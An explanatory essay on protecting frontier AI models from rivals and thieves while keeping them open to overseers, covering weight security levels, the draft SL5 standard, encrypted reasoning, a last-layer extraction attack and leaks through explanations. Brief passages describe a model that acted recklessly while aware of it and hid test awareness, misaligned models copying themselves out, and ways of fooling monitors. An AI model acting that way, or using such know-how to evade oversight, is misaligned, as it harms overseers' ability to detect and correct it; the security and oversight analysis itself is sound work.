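# Hiding AI models from adversaries while keeping them open to their overseers

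## The question, the parties and the kinds of access

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write their own. The companies behind the strongest ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep them closed. Customers can send a model requests over the internet and get answers, but they cannot download it or look inside it. This protects an expensive product from rivals and keeps a potentially dangerous tool away from thieves and hostile states, but it also makes the model hard for outsiders to check. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay on privately held models, recommends giving outsiders more oversight of these systems while still protecting them from rival companies, hackers and geopolitical adversaries.

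Anthropic's model Claude shows how the two aims conflict. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company sends the full reasoning to customers only in encrypted form, so that rivals cannot use it to train their own models. A safety team wants to read the same text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. OpenAI does this with its own coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitoring model that reviews each agent's reasoning and actions after a session and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

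The question is whether a developer can keep this text from the rival without also keeping it from the safety team. This looks easy with Claude, because Anthropic holds the key and can read its own copy. It is harder when the overseers work outside the company, or when the hiding happens inside the model and leaves nothing to decrypt.

### Who does the checking

Here, an adversary is anyone the owner wants to stop from copying the model, probing it or predicting what it will do. An overseer is anyone with a legitimate duty to check the model. Overseers differ a lot in what they can see, so a measure that blocks one overseer's view can leave another's unchanged.

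The owner, the company that trains and runs the model, starts with full access to it, but security measures can shut out some of the company's employees. If fewer employees can reach the model, research slows down and fewer people scrutinize it. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, counts these as drawbacks for a company that tightens its security unilaterally.

Outside auditors see only what a model's owner lets them see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists several auditors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and METR, which measures how substantial a task an AI can carry out. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but its access depends partly on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic had let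 it test Claude Mythos 5, but the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

Customers may also have good reason to ask why an agent deleted a file or turned down a loan. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, they can get at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. A different model writes the summary, many Claude models return none unless the customer asks, and no setting returns the original. Encryption therefore hides the original reasoning from every customer but not from Anthropic's own safety team. Its effect on an auditor or a government depends on what Anthropic agrees to show them.

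### What there is to hide

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. An "open-weight" model is one whose developer has published the weights. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes an input. They change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same between requests. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, chiefly its weights and activations, to explain what the model does.

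A reasoning model's trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. A raw trace is the complete, unedited text. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what they can see, especially the trace. Even a raw trace can leave things out. Anthropic's interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. The model also showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. An overseer who could see the trace but not the activations would have missed some of this.

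Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it is adversarial when the owner has forbidden it. The copyist never needs the weights. Raw reasoning is particularly good material because it contains the working as well as the answer, and Anthropic warns that the copy can pick up the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Probing is a looser term for querying a model systematically to learn what its owner has not disclosed. (An "activation probe" is something else, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, and overseers use it as a tool.)

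Developers also guard their methods. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a company can gather weights onto a few secured servers, but algorithmic insights, which make training more efficient, are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Most of the cases below concern the model itself, where the owner knows what it has to protect.

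### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors describe access by how much of a model's inner workings they can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each giving auditors a deeper view and more documentation than the one before. Hurel and colleagues adopted these levels and listed the data that belong to each.

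| Level | What the observer gets | What the observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers, refusals, basic documentation | Whether the model shows a dangerous ability or bad behaviour on the inputs the observer thought to try |
| Grey-box | Also some internals: token probabilities, raw reasoning, selected activations | How likely the model was to answer differently; whether it failed a task, refused it or held back |
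| White-box | Also the weights, all activations, training data and internal documents | What happens inside the model; abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |

Black-box testing is weakest at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Access to token probabilities helps. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. An evaluator who can read these probabilities doesn't have to estimate them by asking the same question hundreds of times. With white-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means retraining it a little, to see whether a dangerous ability surfaces.

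The two groups disagree about which level of access includes a model's raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box evaluators sometimes get it, while Hurel and colleagues classify it as grey-box. The grey-box classification makes more sense, because every paying customer has black-box access and Anthropic encrypts raw reasoning to keep it from its customers.

Deeper access also means more can leak. The usual answer is privileged access, which gives only named overseers the deeper view. Some proposals rely on secure enclaves for this, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Through attestation, the hardware provides a signed statement identifying the software inside the enclave, so each side knows which software is processing its secrets.

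### Three ways of hiding

The owner can keep a record intact but restrict who may read it, as with encrypted reasoning or weights on a locked server. The owner can still open the full record to an auditor later.

The owner can also alter the copy that outsiders receive, for instance by sending a summary or rewriting the text so that someone trying to copy the model learns less from it. Anthropic combines this with encryption by sending a summary along with an encrypted block that contains the original text. An outsider who gets only the altered copy has to trust that it matches the original. The owner can still read the original if it has kept it.

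The remaining option is to change the model so that it leaves no legible record. Even if nobody intends it, a model might learn to reason in a form that people cannot read, or to write a trace that omits or disguises what shaped its behaviour. Researchers call this obfuscated reasoning. OpenAI finds the reasoning of today's models generally easy to monitor but warns that this may not last.

Only the last of these seems likely to make the owner lose its own view of the model. The following cases test whether that is right, and whether the owner's loss depends on which kind of hiding it uses.

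### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have argued about this kind of secrecy since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble". In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. The owner can change a short key in minutes, but a design that thousands of machines share is much harder to change once it leaks. Most security specialists think poorly of the opposite policy, security by obscurity, which relies on the adversary not knowing how the system works. Machine-learning researchers have largely adopted this view. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), a secret design adds little security.

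People disagreed about the scope of Kerckhoffs's principle before anyone applied it to AI. *Increased security through open source* (2008) discusses whether it covers only a system's design or also its implementation, the actual code. The two hardly differed in Kerckhoffs's day, but they differ enormously in modern software. In a language model they are again hard to separate, because the weights determine nearly all of the model's behaviour and a diagram of its architecture tells a reader very little about what it will do. The weights are therefore both the secret and the design, which Kerckhoffs would let the enemy see.

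Carlini and colleagues, writing about defences against hostile inputs, suggest that anything a defender keeps secret should be easy to replace and impossible for an adversary to extract by querying the system. Model weights do badly on both counts. Replacing them means training a new model at great expense, and the thief still has a working copy of the old one, whereas a stolen key can't decrypt new messages once the owner has changed it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) likens extracting weights to recovering the key of a cipher. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an adversary who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs still can't recover the key, but nobody designs neural networks that way. The owner of a frontier model therefore lacks the kind of assurance a cipher gives, though this doesn't mean that a stranger can extract the weights through a chat window.

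The case against obscurity long rested on experience and anecdote. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, supplied a proof. In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Honest hackers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and malicious ones exploit it. Examining an open system is free, and examining a closed one costs something. If *n* hackers search the same system, hacker *i* finds the flaw first with probability

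*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / (*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)),

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill. Honest and malicious hackers are equally skilled on average, but a flaw is usually worth more to the malicious ones, and that turns out to be enough. Suppose a closed system costs 3 units to examine, and a flaw is worth 2 to an honest researcher and 10 to a criminal. Only the criminal will bother to look. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers about, an honest hacker is more likely to get there first on any open system than on any closed one, and a malicious hacker less likely. They argue that "enough" is realistic, since with five hackers expected on a system the chance that nobody examines it is already below 0.7%. The proof does not automatically carry over if everyone has to pay even a small cost to examine an open system.

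Park and Park remark that AI companies now use the obscurity argument to justify keeping models secret. Their result only partly rebuts that argument, because it concerns flaws that somebody can repair. A weakness in a model's safeguards is often repairable, so more honest examiners should help. But a rival who copies a model wants the model itself, and no patch can take it back. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) accepts that nobody can revoke a download. But the law firm also sees an element of obscurity in closed weights, which hold off weaker attackers but do little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal the trained model. On that view, closing the weights only delays attackers. The signers of an industry letter covered in SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* go further and argue that openness may itself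 be a path to safety.

Some security researchers dispute Kerckhoffs's principle. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) argues that the attacker has the advantage when a defender must withstand unhindered probing. A developer who limits what strangers may ask a model, or how much each answer reveals, is restricting that probing.

The principle still applies to everything around the weights. A company can publish how it protects them, and invite people to find flaws, without publishing the weights themselves. Privileged access is harder to place in the old debate, which mostly assumes that a system is open to everyone or closed to everyone. In Park and Park's terms, privileged access makes examination easier for a few honest examiners and no easier for everybody else. It gives up scrutiny from people the owner would not have thought, or wanted, to invite.

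## Locking up model weights: the draft Security Level 5 standard

The most direct way to stop people from copying a model is to lock up its weights and give very few people access to them. The owner still has the weights, but the strictest plans for protecting them also hinder the employees whose job is to study the model's internals.

### RAND's five security levels

Most of these plans build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024) that draws on interviews with 32 experts in AI, security and government. The report focuses on weights partly because someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

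RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes and lists 44 methods of attack, 38 from the 2024 report and six new. The methods range from guessing at badly configured systems to bribery and armed break-ins.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What such an attacker has | Some of the added protections |
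|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Restricted interfaces; fewer people with access |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output; encryption while the model runs |
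| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to change how researchers work, because it has to stop insiders as well as outsiders. RAND proposes that at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to copy them. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

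At level 3, nobody may directly open the file that holds the weights, and RAND offers three substitutes. Researchers can call functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. They can run any code on a server that limits outgoing data to perhaps one gigabyte a month. Or they can work without limits in a sealed room, on computers with no outside connections, and carry no electronics in or out.

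If each person could remove one gigabyte a month, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and fifty people working together would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, which would cut both times by at least 90 percent.

Popular software for interpretability research doesn't fit any of the three arrangements, RAND notes, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

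### What the draft standard requires

RAND judged level 5 impossible in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, wants level 5 to be an option for AI companies by 2028 or 2029, and wants them to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, described around 40 members from across the industry. The group has since grown to about 100 on the technical side alone, and in March 2026 it released version 0.1 of a standard. According to the draft, security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

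In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for the strongest attacker RAND describes, one with skills years ahead of anything public. They have in mind a company whose models can almost do AI research on their own. Such a model is worth more to the company for internal use than as a product, so the company loses less by cutting it off from the internet than it would with a chatbot that has millions of customers.

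The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Every system that touches a protected model's weights sits in a Weight Enclave, a smaller isolated zone within the network. (These are not the secure enclaves found inside processors.) Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. To move more data out than the limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

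As a backstop, hardware limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that even an undetected thief can't get a whole model out in a useful time. This works only while models are much larger than the answers they need to send, and the draft doesn't specify the limit.

The draft standard suggests, among other ways to save bandwidth, removing a model's "thinking tokens", which make up its reasoning trace, before an answer leaves the enclave. A safety team outside the enclave could then no longer read the traces. The company could avoid this by running its monitor inside the enclave, but it would have to plan for that, because the draft mentions removing the tokens only as a way to save bandwidth.

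The draft is equally strict about people. The company decides which sensitive operations need two people's approval. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five clearance levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. It rescreens custodians every 13 months and restricts what they may do after they leave.

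All the network's hardware, and every place where staff can access the network, must be inside a shielded area. The area normally has no windows, and wireless devices and video calls are never allowed there. Only custodians may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

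### An interpretability researcher in the enclave

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a model behaves better when it detects a possible test. They would like to run it on a few prompts, look at the activations, and follow up anything odd by looking elsewhere. Then they might switch off part of the model to see whether the behaviour changes. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. The draft says that it, like training and fine-tuning, needs direct access to the weights, so it has to happen in a Weight Enclave.

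Researchers often do this kind of work in a notebook, a program that runs a few lines of code, shows the result and waits for more. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding environments from Weight Enclaves. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters, and the chips can't run unsigned code. The researcher therefore has to write a program outside the enclave, submit it, wait for approval, run it, and get back only as much output as the bandwidth limit allows. Answering a follow-up question that the program doesn't cover means repeating the whole process.

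This is worse for exploratory work than for most other work. An engineer who trains a model usually knows beforehand what the program should do, and may then run it for weeks. An interpretability researcher often doesn't know what to look for until the previous result comes in. If a project takes thirty looks at the model, at five minutes each, they fit into an afternoon. If every look needed new code and approval took a day, the project would take six working weeks. The one-day figure is only an illustration, because the draft sets no time for approval. But with delays anywhere near that long, researchers would stop testing ideas that seemed unlikely to work, and nobody would know what those tests would have found.

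The limit on data would also affect research. To train an activation probe, a researcher might collect a million activation vectors. If each vector contains 10,000 numbers of two bytes, the set takes up 20 gigabytes, which is twenty months' allowance at the rate RAND suggested for level 3. The data and most of the analysis would therefore have to stay in the enclave.

The company must screen all outside data for adversarial content, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The filter should therefore also catch jailbreaks that researchers bring in to study what they do inside the model. Human reviewers can release quarantined material, but researchers would face another wait.

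A fairly obvious remedy for the coding ban is to get one flexible tool approved and reuse it. A signed program could let the researcher choose the prompt, the part of the model and the measurement without writing new code. It is uncertain how flexible the program could be. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an attacker could combine several harmless operations into one that leaks data. They suggest that chips run operations only in an approved sequence, or that engineers merge operations into fixed blocks and check that the blocks can't leak data. They list as an open question whether either approach is feasible for interpretability, training or fine-tuning.

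How much of a burden these measures would be is still a matter of judgement. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for lost research time, and RAND's experts differed widely in their estimates of what the strictest measures would cost. According to MATS, a research training programme that lists members of the Task Force as mentors, the team is now prototyping a mock SL5 set-up. That would be a good place to measure the lost research time, by giving the same interpretability problem to two groups of researchers, one working under the rules and one without them.

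### Research that never touches the weights

Most researchers may not need the weights. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on its servers. According to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, AI companies should build a similar service for their own staff. Redwood, which had early access to Tinker, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

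With Tinker, the weights stay on the server and the researcher's computer sends instructions. The server first attaches a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to the model. The researcher then sends some examples and a loss function, which is a formula that scores the model's output. The server runs the model on the examples, calculates how to adjust the extra weights to improve the score, and makes the adjustment when the researcher asks for it. The researcher can prompt the altered model and download the LoRA, but not the underlying model. These operations are enough for most common training methods.

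RAND had proposed a similar arrangement for level 3, but warned that an engineer who can run a model with any loss function could easily extract the weights. Tinker's loss functions work on the model's output, which should reduce that risk, though a company would want to check this before relying on the design. Redwood Research also warns that a researcher might use the interface to train bad behaviour into a model without the monitors noticing. It is unclear whether anyone can prevent that.

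Redwood's informed guess is that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies do so on machines with access to the weights. If so, current practice is far from the SL5 draft. These researchers could copy a model, or run it without leaving a record of what it wrote. They could also practise fooling a model the company uses as a monitor. An interface like Tinker would make all of this harder and would let the company log everything its strongest models produce. In this respect tighter security helps the overseers, who can't check a model's behaviour if colleagues are running it out of their sight.

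Some research needs closer access, but a less dangerous model is often enough. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work on an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, before the model is very capable. People who work on the first stage of training already experiment mostly with small models. The SL5 draft allows for this by letting lower-risk models run outside the Weight Enclaves.

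Redwood names interpretability as the main class of research that needs detailed access to the weights of frontier models. Researchers can develop and debug a method on a small model before submitting the code for signature. But findings about a small model may not hold for a large one, and the small model may not even show the behaviour in question. To check whether a particular model is safe, someone eventually has to examine that model's internals.

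A richer interface could cover part of this work. It might let researchers record activations or add a chosen vector to them partway through a run, which is nearly all that many current experiments need. The nnsight software already lets researchers send operations like these to models on remote machines. But each new operation gives an attacker something else to exploit, especially in combination with the others. Experiments also slow down if the researcher's own computer has to calculate each change, because the server must wait for the result.

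Redwood doesn't think a company has to solve this completely. Letting even 10% of researchers keep direct access would be a big improvement, because the security staff could concentrate on them. Interpretability researchers would probably make up much of that 10%, and they would work under closer watch than anyone else in the company.

### A stolen model has no overseers

The best reason to accept these burdens is that the owner can't get a stolen model back, while a safety team that loses six weeks to code reviews can make up the time later. After a theft, the thief can use the model without any monitoring, as RAND points out, and the owner can't read the stolen copy's reasoning, block its users or shut it down.

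This is a strong argument for protecting the weights, but it doesn't justify every rule equally. The cap on outgoing data limits a theft even if everything else fails. The ban on interactive coding adds less once the cap is in place, and it probably hinders interpretability researchers more than the cap does. RAND's level 3 lets people run any code behind an output limit or in a sealed room, and the SL5 facilities are already sealed rooms. Thiergart and colleagues presumably go further because they expect much stronger attackers, who might have taken over a researcher's computer or planted someone on the staff. Code review would catch some of the code these attackers tried to run.

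RAND's experts disagreed about output limits such as the cap. Some thought they were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm such work.

A rule that protects the weights from spies but hinders interpretability work could also make a company slower to notice a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend. Interpretability is one way to detect such a model. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically against this, although many of its defences against spies would help.

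### Encrypting a model while it runs

Companies can also protect weights from the computers that run them by using confidential computing, which keeps a model encrypted except inside a secure enclave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks it fourth in importance and recommends that it cover a system's whole life cycle, from the incoming prompt to the delivered answer. Confidential computing wasn't ready for production in mid-2024, but RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step.

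Confidential computing no longer has to slow models down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right software and settings, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run models almost as fast with it as without it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that encryption in use can require bigger changes to a company's infrastructure and make models harder to debug and train, though it describes encrypted inference, the running of a finished model, as the easier case. Engineers debug a model by looking at what it computes along the way, and interpretability researchers need to see the same computations. The encryption is meant to hide them from whoever controls the machine. The benchmark measured how fast the chips work, so it doesn't show how long it takes a person to find out what a model is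 doing.

A company can build approved ways of looking into the system, but it has to plan them early. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory protection still depends on the computer's main processor and that Nvidia's threat model leaves out physical attacks, so the chips fall short of SL5. New security features take years to develop, and companies must request them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. If interpretability researchers need a safe way to read activations out of a locked chip, someone has to request that at the same stage.

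### Restricting who knows how a model works

A company worried about spies may also limit what its researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels for protecting the techniques behind a model against the same five classes of attacker. They based the levels on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. They describe what each level would require but don't recommend that anyone adopt it. They think most frontier developers might already be doing much of what the lowest levels require.

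The main tool is compartmentalisation: dividing research into areas and telling people only what they need to know. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company keeps a list of who belongs to each compartment, gives compartments codenames and has members sign separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, and even a privileged user in one can't read another's files or attach a debugger to its programs. At level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff can no longer work remotely on protected insights, and some might have to live on site.

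Under these rules, an interpretability researcher could have full access to a model's weights and still be unable to explain its behavior. For example, they might find that the model treats one kind of request very oddly. The cause may be the data or rewards that another team used in training, but if that team's methods belong to a different compartment, the researcher can't ask about them. At level 5, there may be no one who is allowed to know both what the researcher found and how the model was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that compartmentalization is particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

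They expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, which are easier to contain. The experts at their workshop generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it would be disruptive, but they argued at length about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption.

A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights to the same degree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 with its weights and stays at level 2 with its insights. Interpretability researchers there would still have to queue for access to the model, but they would have a better chance of finding out how their colleagues had trained it.

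## Limiting what queries reveal: token probabilities, explanations and bans on probing

Companies that keep a model's weights secret may still let customers query it. Along with the answer, some interfaces return the probabilities of the tokens the model might have written, or an explanation of its decision. Researchers have shown that both can reveal parts of a model or its training data. Providers have therefore reduced what they return, and they ban people whose queries look suspicious, including some who were only testing the model's safety.

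### The last layer of a model for under $20

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, using only the interface available to any paying customer. Nobody had previously extracted precise information about a commercial language model's weights this way.

The last layer leaks because of its shape. Just before a language model picks its next token, it holds a list of *h* numbers that sums up its calculation so far. The last layer is a matrix **W** that turns this list into *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

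scores = **W** · *g*(*prompt*),

where *g* stands for everything the model does before the last layer. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much longer than the list. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, 4,096 numbers become 32,000 scores. The scores therefore can't vary freely, because every set of them is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns, and those patterns are the columns of **W**. Anyone who sees enough complete sets of scores can count the patterns, which gives the model's width *h*, and can then work out **W** itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

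No provider returned scores for every possible token. OpenAI gave customers the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but a setting called logit bias also let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By using the two features together, customers could work out the rest.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
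| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the work beforehand and later confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two widths for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers didn't extract the last layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the layers they had extracted from the two older ones.

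One layer is a small part of a model, and a thief can't run it on its own. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover more layers and no immediate practical use for what they recovered. Still, a model's width is a clue to its total size, and OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size. Another group found the same weakness at about the same time, so a rival could probably have found it too.

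OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defenses. A provider can remove logit bias, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as keeping a model's output to a set format. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens preserves some of those uses. A provider can also refuse requests that combine logit bias with token probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining token probabilities with another setting.

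A more unusual suggestion is to make the model's last layer look wider than it is. The researchers padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an old open model, so that it appeared to be 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768. An attacker would measure the wrong width, and so would an honest auditor using the same interface.

The provider loses no information under any of these changes, because the model still calculates every score and the provider trims or distorts only what it sends out. The effect on outside evaluators depends on the change. An evaluator who uses token probabilities to estimate how often a model misbehaves can continue as before if the provider bans only their combination with logit bias. If the provider withdraws the probabilities altogether, the evaluator has to go back to questioning the model repeatedly.

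### Why explanations leak

When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant may want to know how much each fact about them counted. A common way to find out is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each input changed slightly. For an image, the gradient can show which pixels mattered.

A gradient that explains a decision also reveals information about the model. In the simplest case, a linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If income has a weight of 3, raising income by one unit raises the score by 3, so the gradient for income is 3. The same is true of every other input, so one explanation reveals every weight in the model.

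Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to a small neural network with *d* inputs and one layer of *h* hidden units. The network behaves like a different linear model in each region of its input space, and its gradient changes when an input crosses from one region to the next. These changes reveal the hidden units. If the units' weights are linearly independent, about *h* log *h* gradient queries are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, with high probability. An attacker using ordinary queries, which return only the output, needs at least on the order of *d* × *h* of them.

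The gap exists because the network has *dh* + *h* weights, and an ordinary answer is one number while a gradient is *d* numbers. With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, *dh* is 100,000 and *h* log *h* is a few hundred. The bounds leave out constant factors, so only the rough size of the difference is meaningful. Milli and colleagues also tried a cruder method on image classifiers without assuming they knew the classifiers' design, and it also cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude. They concluded that a company offering standard gradient explanations would in effect be giving its model away.

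Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether an attacker could use an explanation to tell if a record was in the training set. For hospital records, that could reveal that someone had been a patient. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, away from its training examples. Small changes to those examples then hardly affect the output, so the gradients in their explanations are small and even. Records the model hasn't seen are more likely to lie near the boundary, where the gradients are larger. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the variation in its explanation is below a threshold.

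The attack worked on sets of shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. It didn't work on two sets of images, and it did no better than random guessing on census data and the records of diabetic patients. Part of the difference may come from overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning a general rule. The Texas model was right on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. The attack also got stronger the longer a model trained.

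Some explanations resisted the attack. The attacker learned nothing useful from SmoothGrad, for example, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. But Shokri and colleagues attributed this to its use of unrealistic inputs, which can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. Other systems reveal much more because they explain a decision by showing the training examples that most influenced it. For data with many features, an attacker could use these examples to reconstruct almost the whole training set. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records have more influence.

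### What later work adds

Researchers have since reconstructed faces from explanations, inferred people's race and gender, and recovered private inputs on leading commercial platforms, according to *DeepLeak* (2026), a paper on hardening explanations against this kind of leak.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 attack studies and found that none of the defences works everywhere. One reason is that switching explanations off may not help, because an attacker can train a stand-in for the model on its ordinary answers and then compute explanations from the stand-in. Another is that an explanation sent to a customer can leak later. A thief who steals a bank's letter explaining a refusal may be able to work out the applicant's private data from it, and limiting queries to the bank's model would not prevent this.

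The review by Oksuz and colleagues also makes the older results harder to interpret. To measure what an explanation gives away, a researcher should compare the same attacker with and without it, but many studies also changed the method of attack, which makes it hard to say how much the explanation contributed. Explanations can clearly contribute a lot. In one image-recognition study, a copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries with gradient explanations, while an earlier method without them needed 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues also object to calling such attacks "black-box", since a service that hides its weights but returns gradients may reveal nearly as much as the weights would.

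Most of the reviewed studies on copying models concern classifiers of images or tabular data, which are far smaller than a frontier language model. Customers of a frontier model don't get gradients. The closest thing to an explanation they could get is the model's reasoning trace, which companies now hide too.

Refusing to release gradients doesn't affect the owner's own checks, because the owner can compute them on its model at any time. But it deprives the applicant, and anyone auditing the bank from outside, of that information. Refusing may also be self-defeating because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people ask for explanations largely because the models are secret.

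### Limits, identity checks and detection

Even if a provider withholds token probabilities and explanations, it must still give answers, and a rival can train on those. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Providers use several defences against this, none of which requires changing the model's internals.

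| Defence | Effect on a copyist | Owner's view of the model | Effect on an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slows each account | Unchanged | Large tests take longer |
| Identity checks | Makes false accounts harder to open | Unchanged | People without an institution may fail them |
| Detection of suspicious patterns | Exposes groups of accounts | Unchanged | A false alarm can end the research |
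| Noise or altered answers | Spoils the training data | Unchanged if the owner keeps the originals | Results may not describe the real model |
| Terms that forbid probing | Gives grounds for bans and lawsuits | Unchanged | Honest tests may break the rules |

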